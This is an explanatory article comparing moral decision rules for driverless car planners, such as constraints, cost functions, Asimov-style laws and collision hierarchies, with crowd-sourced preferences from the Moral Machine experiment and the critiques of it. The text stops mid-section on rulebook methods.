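# Moral decision rules for driverless cars, compared with crowd-sourced preferences

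## What a driverless car decides and where moral rules can enter

A driverless car, also called an autonomous or automated vehicle, is one whose software does all the driving. Driverless cars are now a common sight in some American cities. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had opened its driverless service in 14 cities by September 2026, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). It completed 1,528,823 rides in California that month, according to Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

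Everyone agrees that a driverless car should avoid hitting people, but people disagree about what it should do when it can make one person safer only by putting another in more danger. Human drivers settle these cases in the moment, by habit, while engineers settle them beforehand for a whole fleet of driverless cars, in code or in training. Researchers have proposed several methods: fixed rules, minimising total harm, sharing risk fairly, ranking the claims of the people at risk, and learning from people's stated preferences. The largest collection of stated preferences comes from the Moral Machine, an MIT website that opened in 2016 and asked visitors whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare.

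### How a planner chooses a path

Perception software first turns the readings of cameras and other sensors into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction software then estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, usually as a spread of probabilities. The planner is the software that then generates possible paths for those few seconds and picks one.

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner whose steps can all be inspected. The planner samples a set of paths and calculates the risk each path poses to every road user. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity, then scores those in the highest level that contains any. The car follows the path with the lowest score, and the planner starts again at the next time step.

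A driverless car chooses its path using constraints and a cost function. A constraint is a condition that a path must meet to be allowed. A cost function is a formula that scores each allowed path, and the car takes the one with the lowest score. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of the field by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), writes the problem in a general form as minimising a cost J, subject to the car staying safe with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a risk tolerance that somebody has to specify.

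The two devices behave very differently, as a widely used benchmark shows. NAVSIM tests planners on recordings of real driving, and *PlanWAM* (2026) gives the scoring formula of its first version:

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

NC checks for collisions that are the car's fault, and DAC checks that the car stays on drivable ground. TTC, or time to collision, registers an imminent crash, EP measures progress along the route, and C measures comfort. A higher score is better, so this is a cost function with the sign reversed. NC and DAC multiply everything else. *Driving on Registers* (2026) explains that failing either one brings the whole score to zero, while the terms in the bracket allow compromise. No amount of progress can therefore make up for driving onto the pavement, but a path that fails completely on comfort loses only 2/12 of a point, the same as it would lose by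 giving up 40% of its progress.

Many recent planners are neural networks that map sensor data directly to a path, but they have kept this structure. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest ones commonly generate candidate paths, score each one and return the best. The scorer is also a neural network, and it learns to imitate a measure of safety, progress and comfort. In Waymo's deployed cars, a learned model produces the paths and a separate onboard layer then verifies them, according to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025).

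### Where a moral judgement enters

Driving at speed is never completely safe. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, the transport researcher Noah Goodall (2014) points out that a passenger car needs three seconds to stop from 100 km/h and a loaded tractor trailer needs eight, and that nobody can predict the surrounding traffic that far ahead. Any path a planner chooses therefore exposes people to some risk. Each person's risk on a given path is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. Goodall considers even crossing a yellow line to give a cyclist more room an ethical decision, because it moves risk from one person to another.

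The risks a driverless car shifts on a single trip are tiny, but they add up across a fleet. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, describes a case from a patent in which a driverless car in the middle lane of a freeway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. The driverless car moves towards the small car because a crash with it would be less severe. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes than truck drivers, without having been asked for their consent.

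Moral judgements can enter the software at every stage of a manoeuvre such as overtaking a cyclist. A designer can put one in a constraint. Geisslinger and colleagues set a maximum acceptable risk, and in their illustration the overtaking path exceeds it, so the car stays behind the cyclist. A lower limit protects cyclists better but slows traffic, and designers cannot choose the limit on engineering grounds alone. If every path exceeds the limit, the planner still has to take one, and its cost function then ignores comfort and progress and counts only risk.

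Some constraints include a less obvious judgement, such as a view about blame within a safety check. *FlowR2A* (2026) lists the collisions that NAVSIM treats as at-fault: front collisions, collisions with stopped objects, and sideways collisions while the car straddles lanes or has left the drivable area. Any other collision leaves the at-fault collision term unchanged.

Moral rules can also enter through the weights a car gives to different outcomes. Goodall reproduces a table from a Google patent about a car stuck behind a truck that hides the traffic light. The car could change lanes for a better view, at some risk. The table multiplies the magnitude of each bad outcome by its probability to get a penalty. Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, while losing the camera's present view has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of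 10%, so each has a penalty of 1. These are sample figures, but any design of this kind must set how much an injury counts against lesser goods. The US Department of Transportation at the time valued preventing a death at $9.4 million and an hour of a person's travel time at $13.30, which makes one life worth roughly 707,000 hours on the road.

Designers must also choose whose risk a cost function counts. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) ran a planner through 683 simulated traffic scenarios with three versions of the risk term. The egoistic version counted only the risk to the car, the altruistic version counted only the risk to others, and the collective version used the average. Compared with the egoistic car, the collective car bore 7.5 to 8.7% more risk, while each of the other road users faced 8.4 to 22.3% less. The altruistic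 car produced the highest total risk because it took on so much itself. At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of the traffic while the other two waited. The other vehicles in these simulations did not react to the car, so the percentages may not carry over to real streets, though the direction of the effect is plausible.

The harm estimate looks like the most technical part. Geisslinger and colleagues start from the change in speed that a crash forces on each party:

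Δv = (other party's mass / combined mass) × closing speed

Suppose a 1,500 kg car at 10 m/s clips a cyclist who is riding the same way at 5 m/s and weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's speed changes by about 4.7 m/s and the car's by about 0.3 m/s. A curve fitted to US crash records then converts this change in speed (Δv) and the area of impact into a harm value between 0 and 1, with separate versions for people inside and outside vehicles. The three researchers left out age and gender on purpose, in line with the advice of ethics committees. Leaving out age is as much a moral decision as including it, and it makes the harm estimates less accurate. Goodall cites crash research in which a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. But a planner that used this fact to minimise expected deaths would, other things being equal, steer towards the younger person.

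A learned planner gets this judgement from its training. Under the NAVSIM formula above, a car that squeezes past a cyclist loses no points as long as no collision is imminent, and it gains points for progress. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) reports this kind of behaviour. A learned driver without ethical constraints followed a cyclist on a two-way road, began to overtake as soon as the projected collision disappeared, and left an uncomfortably small gap. The version with ethical constraints kept its distance and did not overtake.

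Experts do not fully agree on how strictly a driverless car should follow traffic law. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts about a car that comes up behind a slow cyclist on a road with solid double yellow lines. The opposite lane is empty and the passenger has a meeting to get to. The experts consistently put safety first, and their answers left room for flexibility about the rules. When asked more generally what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, several treated obedience to traffic law as a strict moral baseline, while at least one would override the law where fairness or safety required it.

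### Machine ethics and the trolley problem

Machine ethics studies how to design machines that act in morally acceptable ways. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys 49 papers from the field, which describe 48 systems. It repeats the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicitly and explicitly ethical machines. An aircraft autopilot is implicitly ethical because its designers cared about safety but put no moral premises in its program. An explicitly ethical machine has such premises in its code or its reasoning. The Geisslinger planner is therefore explicitly ethical, while a network that has only learned to score well on safety, progress and comfort is at most implicitly ethical.

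Most people associate the subject with a thought experiment called the trolley problem. In the version that the British philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967, the driver of a runaway tram can either stay on a track with five workers on it or steer onto a track with one. Judith Jarvis Thomson later named the problem and developed other versions, including one in which the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a bridge into the tram's path. Many people who would divert the tram refuse to push the man, although one person dies in either case. Philosophers use such pairs to find out what affects people's judgement besides the number of deaths. The driverless version replaces the driver with software. Goodall values it as a stress test, since a sound design should give a defensible answer even in a rare case. Its weakness is that it offers two options with certain results,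 whereas real planning software has to choose among many paths using only probabilities. Some critics also argue that such dilemmas are too rare to matter.

Moral philosophers have long disagreed about what makes an act right. In duty-based ethics, or deontology, an act is right if it accords with moral rules and duties, even where breaking them would do more good. Outcome-based ethics, or consequentialism, judges acts by their results, and its best-known form, utilitarianism, requires maximising total well-being. A utilitarian would steer the tram towards the one worker, while someone who accepts a strict duty not to kill may refuse. Both approaches can cause problems when programmed into a car. Goodall describes a car that follows a literal rule never to harm a human and so might not brake before a crash, because braking causes whiplash. To illustrate the problem with judging by outcomes,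 he describes a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists and always picks the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive.

Duties correspond only loosely to constraints, and outcomes to cost functions. A maximum acceptable risk, for example, is a constraint that concerns outcomes. Designers can also combine duty-based and outcome-based theories. Radiation protection already does this by limiting each individual's dose while also trying to reduce overall harm, and Goodall expects driverless cars to need a similar mixture.

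### Starting from principles or from judgements

A top-down design starts from a moral principle, which engineers translate into code. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that has a ranked list of principles, such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property", and picks the action that violates the list least. People can inspect such a design before it goes on the road. But general principles are vague, so engineers have to choose one interpretation of them when they write the code.

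A bottom-up design starts from human judgements about particular cases. In one system that Charisi and colleagues describe, each case pairs a more ethical action with a less ethical one, and integers record how far each action involves features such as harm, benefit or respect for autonomy. The program extracts a general rule from these comparisons, so nobody has to state a principle in advance. However, Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that a machine may learn the wrong rule or fail on cases unlike those in its data. The result also depends on whose judgements are used. Fixed rules, harm minimisation, risk sharing and the ranking of claims are top-down approaches, while learning from votes or human feedback is bottom-up, although hybrids exist.

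### The shared example

One invented crash allows a comparison of all these designs. A driverless car carries a single passenger. Two pedestrians cross in front of it against the signal, and a cyclist rides lawfully alongside. The planner has three paths left, with these probabilities of death:

| Path | Each of the two pedestrians | Passenger | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0 |
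| B: swerve towards the cyclist | 0 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| C: swerve into a barrier | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 |

The numbers are not based on crash data or simulation. The example simplifies by treating death as the only harm, so severity is the same for everyone and a person's risk is the probability in the table. It also gives the planner exact probabilities, which no real planner has.

The case is a dilemma, meaning that every available path is likely to harm someone. Each path leaves at least one person with a chance of death of 0.30 or more, far above any limit a designer would set for normal driving. A maximum acceptable risk would therefore rule out all three paths, and the car would have to use whatever fallback rule the designer had provided. Some facts outside the table may also matter. The pedestrians are the only people who broke a traffic rule, the cyclist is in danger only if the car turns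 towards the bicycle, and the passenger is the only one of the four who got into the car.

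## How the Moral Machine measured public preferences

The team behind the Moral Machine asked people whether such facts should count, and how much. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions made between June 2016 and December 2017 by about 2.3 million visitors from 233 countries and territories.

### The dilemmas

Visitors saw two pictures, one for each possible outcome of the brake failure. The car killed one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. Visitors answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on the outcome they preferred. They could not tell the car to slow down or pick at random, and they could decline a dilemma only by leaving the site.

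The software filled each group with one to five characters from a set of 20: a man, a woman, a pregnant woman, a baby in a stroller, a boy, a girl, an elderly man, an elderly woman, a large man, a large woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog, a cat, and male and female versions of an athlete, an executive and a doctor.

Each session had 13 dilemmas and covered nine attributes. Twelve of the dilemmas tested six of these attributes, with two dilemmas each for species, number, age, gender, physical fitness and social status. The other dilemma was completely random. In every dilemma, the software also varied the remaining three attributes: which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was riding in the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing with or against the signal.

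The two groups in each of the twelve dilemmas were closely matched. In dilemmas about age, the software paired each younger character with an older one of the same sex, such as a boy with a man or a woman with an elderly woman. There are six such pairs, and choosing one to five of them, with repeats allowed, gives 461 different line-ups. In dilemmas about number, one group contained all the characters in the other, plus extra members, so a visitor might have to choose between a woman and a woman with a doctor. None of the twelve dilemmas set one child against five elderly people.

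Awad and colleagues count 1,421,927 line-ups across the six attributes. Each can appear in 18 versions (2 for staying or swerving × 3 for where the groups are × 3 for the signals), which gives 25,594,686 dilemmas. No conventional survey could cover so many, but because the software picked dilemmas at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each attribute without an answer to every one.

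### Turning clicks into a number

The published results are average marginal component effects, or AMCEs. An AMCE measures how much one attribute changes the probability that people spare a group, averaged over all settings of the other attributes:

AMCE = average of [P(spared, with the attribute) − P(spared, with its opposite)]

Suppose 400 visitors each choose between a child and an elderly person. These numbers are invented:

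| Who dies if the car stays on course | Decisions | Child spared | Elderly person spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| Elderly person | 200 | 160 | 40 |

Visitors spare the child in 70% of the decisions in the top row and 80% in the bottom row, an average of 75%. They spare the elderly person in the rest, an average of 25%, so the AMCE of being young is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. Staying on course spares the elderly person in the top row and the child in the bottom row. Visitors choose it in 60 decisions in the top row and 160 in the bottom row, which is 220 out of 400, or 55%. They choose to swerve in the other 45%, so the AMCE of inaction is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10.

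An AMCE measures how much an attribute changes the probability that people spare a group. When every dilemma sets the two kinds of group against each other, an AMCE of 0.49 means that people spared the favoured group in 74.5% of decisions and the other in 25.5%. The 0.49 is the difference between those two rates, though it is easy to misread as a share of people. An AMCE also doesn't show how many elderly people the public would trade for one child.

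The pairing rules also affect the size of the estimated effects. During the main period of data collection, the age dilemmas never set young against young, and the gender dilemmas never set men against men. Awad and colleagues later added a few same-type dilemmas but left them out of the main results. They expected that giving same-type dilemmas equal representation would halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status, increase those of inaction, legality and being a pedestrian, and leave the effect of number unchanged. The age effect would then be about 0.25. The order of the nine attributes, which is often what interests policymakers, therefore depends partly on a design choice.

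### The worldwide results

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. For age, the gap was 0.49. Next came a moderate preference for pedestrians who crossed legally over those who did not, followed by preferences for people of higher social status, for the fit over the large, and for women over men. The status result comes only from comparing executives with homeless people. The weakest preferences were for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car stay on course. The gap for staying on course was 0.06, meaning that visitors chose to stay in 53% of decisions and to swerve in 47%.

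The researchers also calculated the effect of the number of characters separately for one, two, three and four extra characters. The effect of two extra characters matched the average effect.

Awad and colleagues also ranked the characters, using the completely random dilemmas in which one character stood alone on one side. They compared each character with a lone adult man or woman. People spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman most, followed by the doctors. The lowest five, in descending order, were the elderly man, the elderly woman, the dog, the criminal and the cat, so people spared a dog slightly more readily than a criminal. The girl's probability of survival was 0.15 higher than an adult's, and the cat's was 0.16 lower. These differences are much smaller than the 0.49 for age, probably in part because a lone character in a random dilemma often faced a larger group,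 and many visitors would have sacrificed anyone who stood alone.

Visitors' characteristics had little effect on their preferences. Among the 492,921 who completed a survey about themselves, none of the nine preferences reversed with age, education, gender, income, politics or religion. Men favoured sparing women, for example, but less strongly than women did. Differences between countries were larger, and the researchers sorted the countries into three broad clusters.

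### The limits the researchers acknowledged

The participants were people who had heard of the site and chose to visit it, not a sample selected by the researchers. Of those who gave their details, about 70% were male, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. To see how much this mattered, the researchers reweighted the American answers to match census data on age, gender, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, apart from the small preference for pedestrians over passengers. This is reassuring, but reweighting assumes, for example, that 60-year-old women who used the site think like those who did not. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the data as definitive evidence of what societies prefer.

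The dilemmas also left out all uncertainty. Every character was certain to die or certain to live, and the car recognized children, doctors and criminals with complete certainty. The researchers call these assumptions technologically unrealistic but say they needed them to keep the project manageable. They also left out personal ties, such as a spouse in the road, because earlier surveys by some of the researchers had found no strong effect.

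Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, give an example of what the Moral Machine obscures by leaving out uncertainty. In the example, conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One program for driverless cars would reduce the deaths to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and another would reduce them to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both programs would result in 20 deaths, and they differ only in how they distribute small risks over millions of miles. The researchers accept that the Moral Machine data cannot show which program is better, but they regard the data as a starting point for experiments that could.

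The Moral Machine researchers also defend the simplicity of the dilemmas. They argue that a realistic crash has so many features that it would be impossible to tell which one drove an answer, and that the conclusions would hold only for that crash. This is a good reason to use simple dilemmas to find out what people care about, but a weaker reason to apply the results to a car's planning software, because the situations it handles are never that simple.

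### What policymakers should do with the data

Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers may reject the public's preferences. For example, a German ethics code from 2017 prohibits distinctions by age, while the public prefers to spare children. Awad and colleagues say policymakers may side with the code, but must then explain why and should expect a strong backlash when a driverless car first sacrifices a child. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, they go further and say that policy experts should settle these trade-offs, rather than a referendum. Experts might use public preferences to break a tie when they cannot agree, and if they reject a preference, they will at least know where to expect resistance. A footnote adds that the answers are not sufficient on their own to inform the programming of cars, because the researchers had to restrict what people could say.

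Critics thought even the original paper went too far. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) objected in a letter to *Nature* titled *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), John Harris accused the researchers of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions" about what cars can decide and the nature of morality and law. As Harris read them, they wanted to find out what the public prefers and then program cars to match.

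That reading has some support. The 2018 paper ends with the prospect of machines that "unerringly follow these moral preferences", and some of its authors had already helped build an automated voting system from the data. But the paper also says that public preferences should not necessarily be the main arbiter of policy, and the 2020 article rules out deciding by majority vote. The researchers and their critics therefore disagree less than the titles suggest about whether the data should settle policy by itself. They still have to settle whether the data is good enough even to inform policy.

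Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, question the Moral Machine researchers' choice of the three strongest preferences as building blocks for machine ethics. The strength of a preference varies by region. In the Eastern cluster of countries, for example, the preference for sparing the law-abiding was stronger than the preference for sparing the young. Strength is also a questionable reason to build a preference into a car, since prejudices can be strong too.

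### Adding the option to treat people equally

A visitor to the Moral Machine who thought that a car should ignore gender had no way to say so. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered. They recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's population, and kept the 2,352 who passed all the attention checks. Each participant considered eight attributes, excluding species, one at a time rather than in crashes involving mixed groups. For gender, one set of participants had to choose between a car that kills men to save women and a car that kills women to save men. The other set could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally.

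When participants had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% chose to treat them equally when that option was available. For age, 77.3% chose equal treatment. It was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more lives. The forced choices closely matched the Moral Machine's results, so neither the new sample nor the simpler questions explain the shift toward equal treatment.

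The wording of the third option was flawed because it did not mention killing. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray changed it to a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). For age, the share fell to 61.1%. Only the result for obeying the law reversed, with 53.1% now preferring to spare people who obeyed it. A third study asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives at stake, and the other also considered age, gender and status. Of these participants, 89.9% chose the car that ignored personal features.

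Bigman and Gray argue that if the Moral Machine had made visitors choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might well have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars to discriminate by race. They argue that the same caution applies to gender, age and class.

In a reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine researchers conceded that visitors could not state a preference for equality, but said that they could still act on one. Someone who thought age irrelevant could ignore it and choose on other grounds, and if millions had done so, the age effect would have been close to zero. The researchers also objected that "treat equally" sounds pleasant, although the same car could be described just as accurately as indiscriminately killing children and elderly people. They noted that when the second study used less attractive wording, support for equality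 dropped by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

The researchers also published data they had held back, from a page that visitors could open after their 13 decisions. It had one slider for each attribute, which visitors could set to show how much that attribute should matter. The midpoint meant equal treatment. In all, 585,531 people, more than 99% of those who saw the page, moved at least one slider. Most people showed a clear preference for saving humans, more lives, the young and the law-abiding. The midpoint was the most common position for gender, fitness, inaction, and pedestrians against passengers. It was also the most common for social status, although the same visitors had favoured high-status characters in their decisions. The researchers accept that this difference over status probably reflects a bias that people would not want a car to act on.

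The slider data is good evidence that the age preference is more than a product of forced choice, but it has its own flaw. Each slider started at the software's estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the answers the visitor had just given, rather than in the middle. People tend to stay near a starting point, and these people had also spent several minutes choosing between children and the elderly. The researchers also ran the analysis using only sliders that people had moved, but this removes only part of the problem.

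The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. If 49% of visitors always spared the young, and the other 51% ignored age and so spared the young half the time, the AMCE would be 0.49. It would also be 0.49 if every visitor spared the young about three times out of four. The worldwide figure is therefore consistent with a slim majority thinking that age should not count at all.

### Equal treatment still needs a rule

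A car that must treat two people equally still has to hit one of them. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) therefore prefer to speak of impartiality, which only specifies what the car should ignore. The car needs another rule for choosing what to do. It could stay on course, pick at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim from one crash to the next. All three rules are impartial, but they can lead to different deaths. If a woman is in the car's path and a man is beside the path, staying on course always kills the woman, while picking at random gives both the same chance of being hit.

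In one study, 102 people each judged nine cases in which a car with faulty brakes had to hit one of two people: a child or an elderly person, a man or a woman, or a doctor or a homeless person. Participants could choose who was hit or choose an impartial rule, with the resulting deaths spelled out. They chose the impartial rule 68.1% of the time overall. By rule, the figure was 76.1% for staying on course, 67.0% for random choice and 61.1% for alternation.

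Age was again the exception, as only 41.2% of answers to the age dilemma were impartial and the rest favoured saving the child. The sample was small, but the result is notable because Bigman co-authored both this study and the 2020 critique. The complaint about wording also doesn't apply here, since none of the options hid the killing.

| Attribute | Forced choices in the Moral Machine | Most common slider position | Would ignore it, in the second study by Bigman and Gray | Chose an impartial rule, in Paulo and colleagues |
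|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Strongly favour the young | Favours the young | 61.1% | 41.2% |
| Social status | Favour higher status | Equal | 84.7% | 73.5% |
| Gender | Favour women | Equal | 92.6% | 89.5% |

Most people chose to treat genders and statuses equally under every method that gave them that option. The Moral Machine's results on these attributes are best read as evidence of bias under pressure, and designers should not take them as instructions. The public is divided on age, and the size of each group depends on how researchers ask the question.

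### Choices made at the wheel

Another doubt is whether people who click on cartoons would make the same choice in a moving car. Several groups have tested this in virtual reality. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017), participants drove towards pairs of obstacles that included objects, animals and people. The 105 participants generally spared humans over animals and the young over the old, according to *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), a review of 29 papers. A simple model that gave each kind of obstacle a value predicted their choices well. Participants were less consistent when they had less time to decide.

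In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) compared methods directly in two studies, with 85 and 93 participants. They varied whether people saw a realistic scene or read a text, whether they wore a headset, and how long they had to decide. These differences had little influence on the choices, and participants again favoured the young over the old and women over men. Both studies still used forced choices, however, so they don't address the objection about the missing option.

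Other experiments in the review by Pucci and Gagliardi gave less clear-cut results. In one, 32 drivers had two seconds to react in poor visibility, and only 43% of those who had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five spared the five. Eye-tracking showed that they barely glanced to either side. Outside traffic, the method can greatly affect the results. In one version of the footbridge dilemma, 70% of participants pushed the man in virtual reality, although only 20% endorsed doing so in a survey.

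In response to findings about panicking drivers, the Moral Machine researchers say they wanted to know what people think best on reflection, because engineers can program a car to do what a human driver would have liked to do but had no time for. That is a fair description of what a driverless car makes possible. But people who are reflecting can also decide that a feature should not count, which makes it harder to excuse the lack of an option to say so.

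In *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, Bertheau, Boetzel and Herrmann (2025) repeated part of the experiment in a laboratory with the original images. They recorded the brain activity of 34 people who first made their own choice and then saw what they took to be an AI's decision. Participants preferred to spare more characters over fewer, humans over pets, and pedestrians over passengers. Their slight preference for staying on course was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising given the small effect and small group. The researchers did not test preferences about age. Participants found the AI's decision much more acceptable when it matched their own.

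### Using the data on the shared example

In the shared example, paths A and C come closest to the Moral Machine's format, since path A mainly endangers two pedestrians and path C mainly endangers one passenger. Turning this choice into a Moral Machine dilemma requires rounding the pedestrians' 0.30 chance of death on path A up to 1. On path C, the passenger's 0.40 chance has to be rounded up to 1 and the pedestrians' 0.05 chance down to 0. The preference for saving more lives then favours path C, as does the weak preference for saving pedestrians over passengers. The even weaker preference for inaction favours path A.

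The results are harder to apply to the pedestrians' red light because the researchers calculated the effect of legality only from dilemmas in which one group of pedestrians crossed legally and the other illegally. The published figure therefore does not measure how much crossing illegally counts against a pedestrian when the alternative is harming a passenger, who has no signal to obey. Path B is also hard to assess because none of the 20 characters is a cyclist. If the cyclist is treated as a law-abiding pedestrian, the preference for saving more lives favors the two people on the crossing, while the preference for saving the law-abiding favors the cyclist. The separate averages for these preferences do not show which would prevail when they conflict.

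It is safer to compare the direction of preferences than their size. A design that minimises deaths can be compared with the preference for saving more lives, which appeared in the forced choices, on the sliders and in the answers to Bigman and Gray's questions. A design that gives weaker protection to people who break traffic rules can be compared with the preference for sparing the law-abiding, though that preference is less secure because it depends on wording. The data provides almost no test of a design that shares risk, because no visitor to the site had to choose between a 5% and a 40% chance of death.

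## Rules that limit what the car may do

Fixed rules are the most familiar way to build moral choices into a machine, and the best-known are Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two.

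The laws have a clear order of priority, but they give no answer in the shared example. Every path puts somebody in serious danger. Swerving breaks the First Law, and so does braking in lane, because the law also covers harm through inaction. The First Law only sorts actions into allowed and forbidden, so it cannot rank three forbidden paths. The Second Law does not apply because nobody has given an order. The Third would favour the path that damages the car least, but damage to the car is no reason to prefer one person's death to another's.

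The car also needs very capable sensors to follow the First Law. The Stanford engineers Gerdes and Thornton (2016) point out in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* that a robot can follow the law only if it knows which actions cause harm. In the film *I, Robot*, a robot calculates two people's chances of survival to several significant figures to decide which one to save. Gerdes and Thornton thought this ability would be much harder to build than the driverless car itself.

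They therefore wrote three laws of their own, which refer to collisions instead of harm. A car should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding it would mean hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not collide with any other object, unless avoiding it would mean hitting a person or a vehicle. A car can follow these laws without estimating anyone's injuries, as long as it can tell people, vehicles and other objects apart.

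### Duties as constraints, other aims as costs

Gerdes and Thornton put some duties into constraints and leave other aims to the cost function. Their basic cost function covers only steering:

J = C₁ × Σ e(i)² + C₂ × Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the predicted gap between the car and its intended path at moment i, and δ(j) is the steering angle at moment j. The weights C₁ and C₂ set how much each part counts. Raising C₂ makes the car steer more gently but lets it drift further from its path.

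A designer could add collisions to this formula with a very large weight, but Gerdes and Thornton see two problems with that, both of which a constraint avoids. When one weight is far larger than another, the calculation can become unstable and produce extreme steering. A weight also obscures the real priority, since the car should never trade off avoiding a pedestrian against steering smoothly.

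It is less obvious where "stay in lane" belongs. Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car on a two-lane road with a shoulder, where an obstacle blocks the car's lane. The car can stop, pass on the left through the oncoming lane, or pass on the right along the shoulder. The invented costs below show how the choice changes when the lane boundary moves from the constraints to the cost function:

| Option | Boundary as a constraint | Boundary as a cost, passing zone | Boundary as a cost, no-passing zone |
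|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the obstacle | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Pass on the left | Not allowed | 20 | 500 |
| Pass on the shoulder | Not allowed | 40 | 40 |
| **Choice** | **Wait** | **Pass on the left** | **Pass on the shoulder** |

The simulated car made the same three choices. When the lane boundary was a constraint, the car stopped and stayed there, which left a larger obstacle for everyone behind it. It could get past the original obstacle if crossing the boundary only carried a penalty. Collisions were always forbidden, so the car could enter the other lane only when there was no oncoming traffic.

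Gerdes and Thornton conclude that avoiding collisions should be a constraint, while traffic law may fit better as a cost to be weighed against other goals. Human drivers already treat traffic law this way when they roll through stop signs, drive slightly over the limit or cross a double yellow line to get around a parked van. Google's early driverless cars had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for other drivers to stop completely. Gerdes and Thornton admit that a robot programmed to bend the law is "somewhat unsettling". Treating the law as a cost also means that somebody has to decide how many minutes of delay justify crossing a line.

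In a dilemma, no path satisfies every constraint, so a planner with only hard constraints would find no solution. Engineers therefore make the constraints soft. The planner adds W × s to J, the quantity it already minimises, where s is the amount by which a path breaks the constraint and W is a very large weight. As long as some path obeys the constraint, s stays at zero. When none does, the planner takes the path with the smallest weighted violation, and engineers can rank constraints by giving them different weights. A car built this way follows duties until they conflict and then weighs outcomes. Gerdes and Thornton describe it as a hybrid of the two kinds of ethics.

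In the shared example, Gerdes and Thornton's collision laws send the car into the barrier on path C, if the probabilities of death can stand in for the probabilities of a collision. The total for pedestrians and cyclists is 0.60 on path A, 0.45 on path B and 0.10 on path C. The passenger has a 40% chance of dying at the barrier, but passengers do not appear in the laws, and a barrier counts only as "any other object". Gerdes and Thornton accept that their laws will sometimes produce worse outcomes than a full calculation of harm, in return for clarity. They illustrate this with a car that causes great property damage to spare a pedestrian a minor injury, which is much easier to accept than a passenger's death.

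### Rules in order of priority

Soft constraints express a hierarchy through weights, but an engineer can also state the hierarchy directly. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method from nuTonomy, a driverless car company that belonged to the car supplier Aptiv. Their method always returns a solution, so when all the possible outcomes are terrible, the car has to pick the least terrible one.

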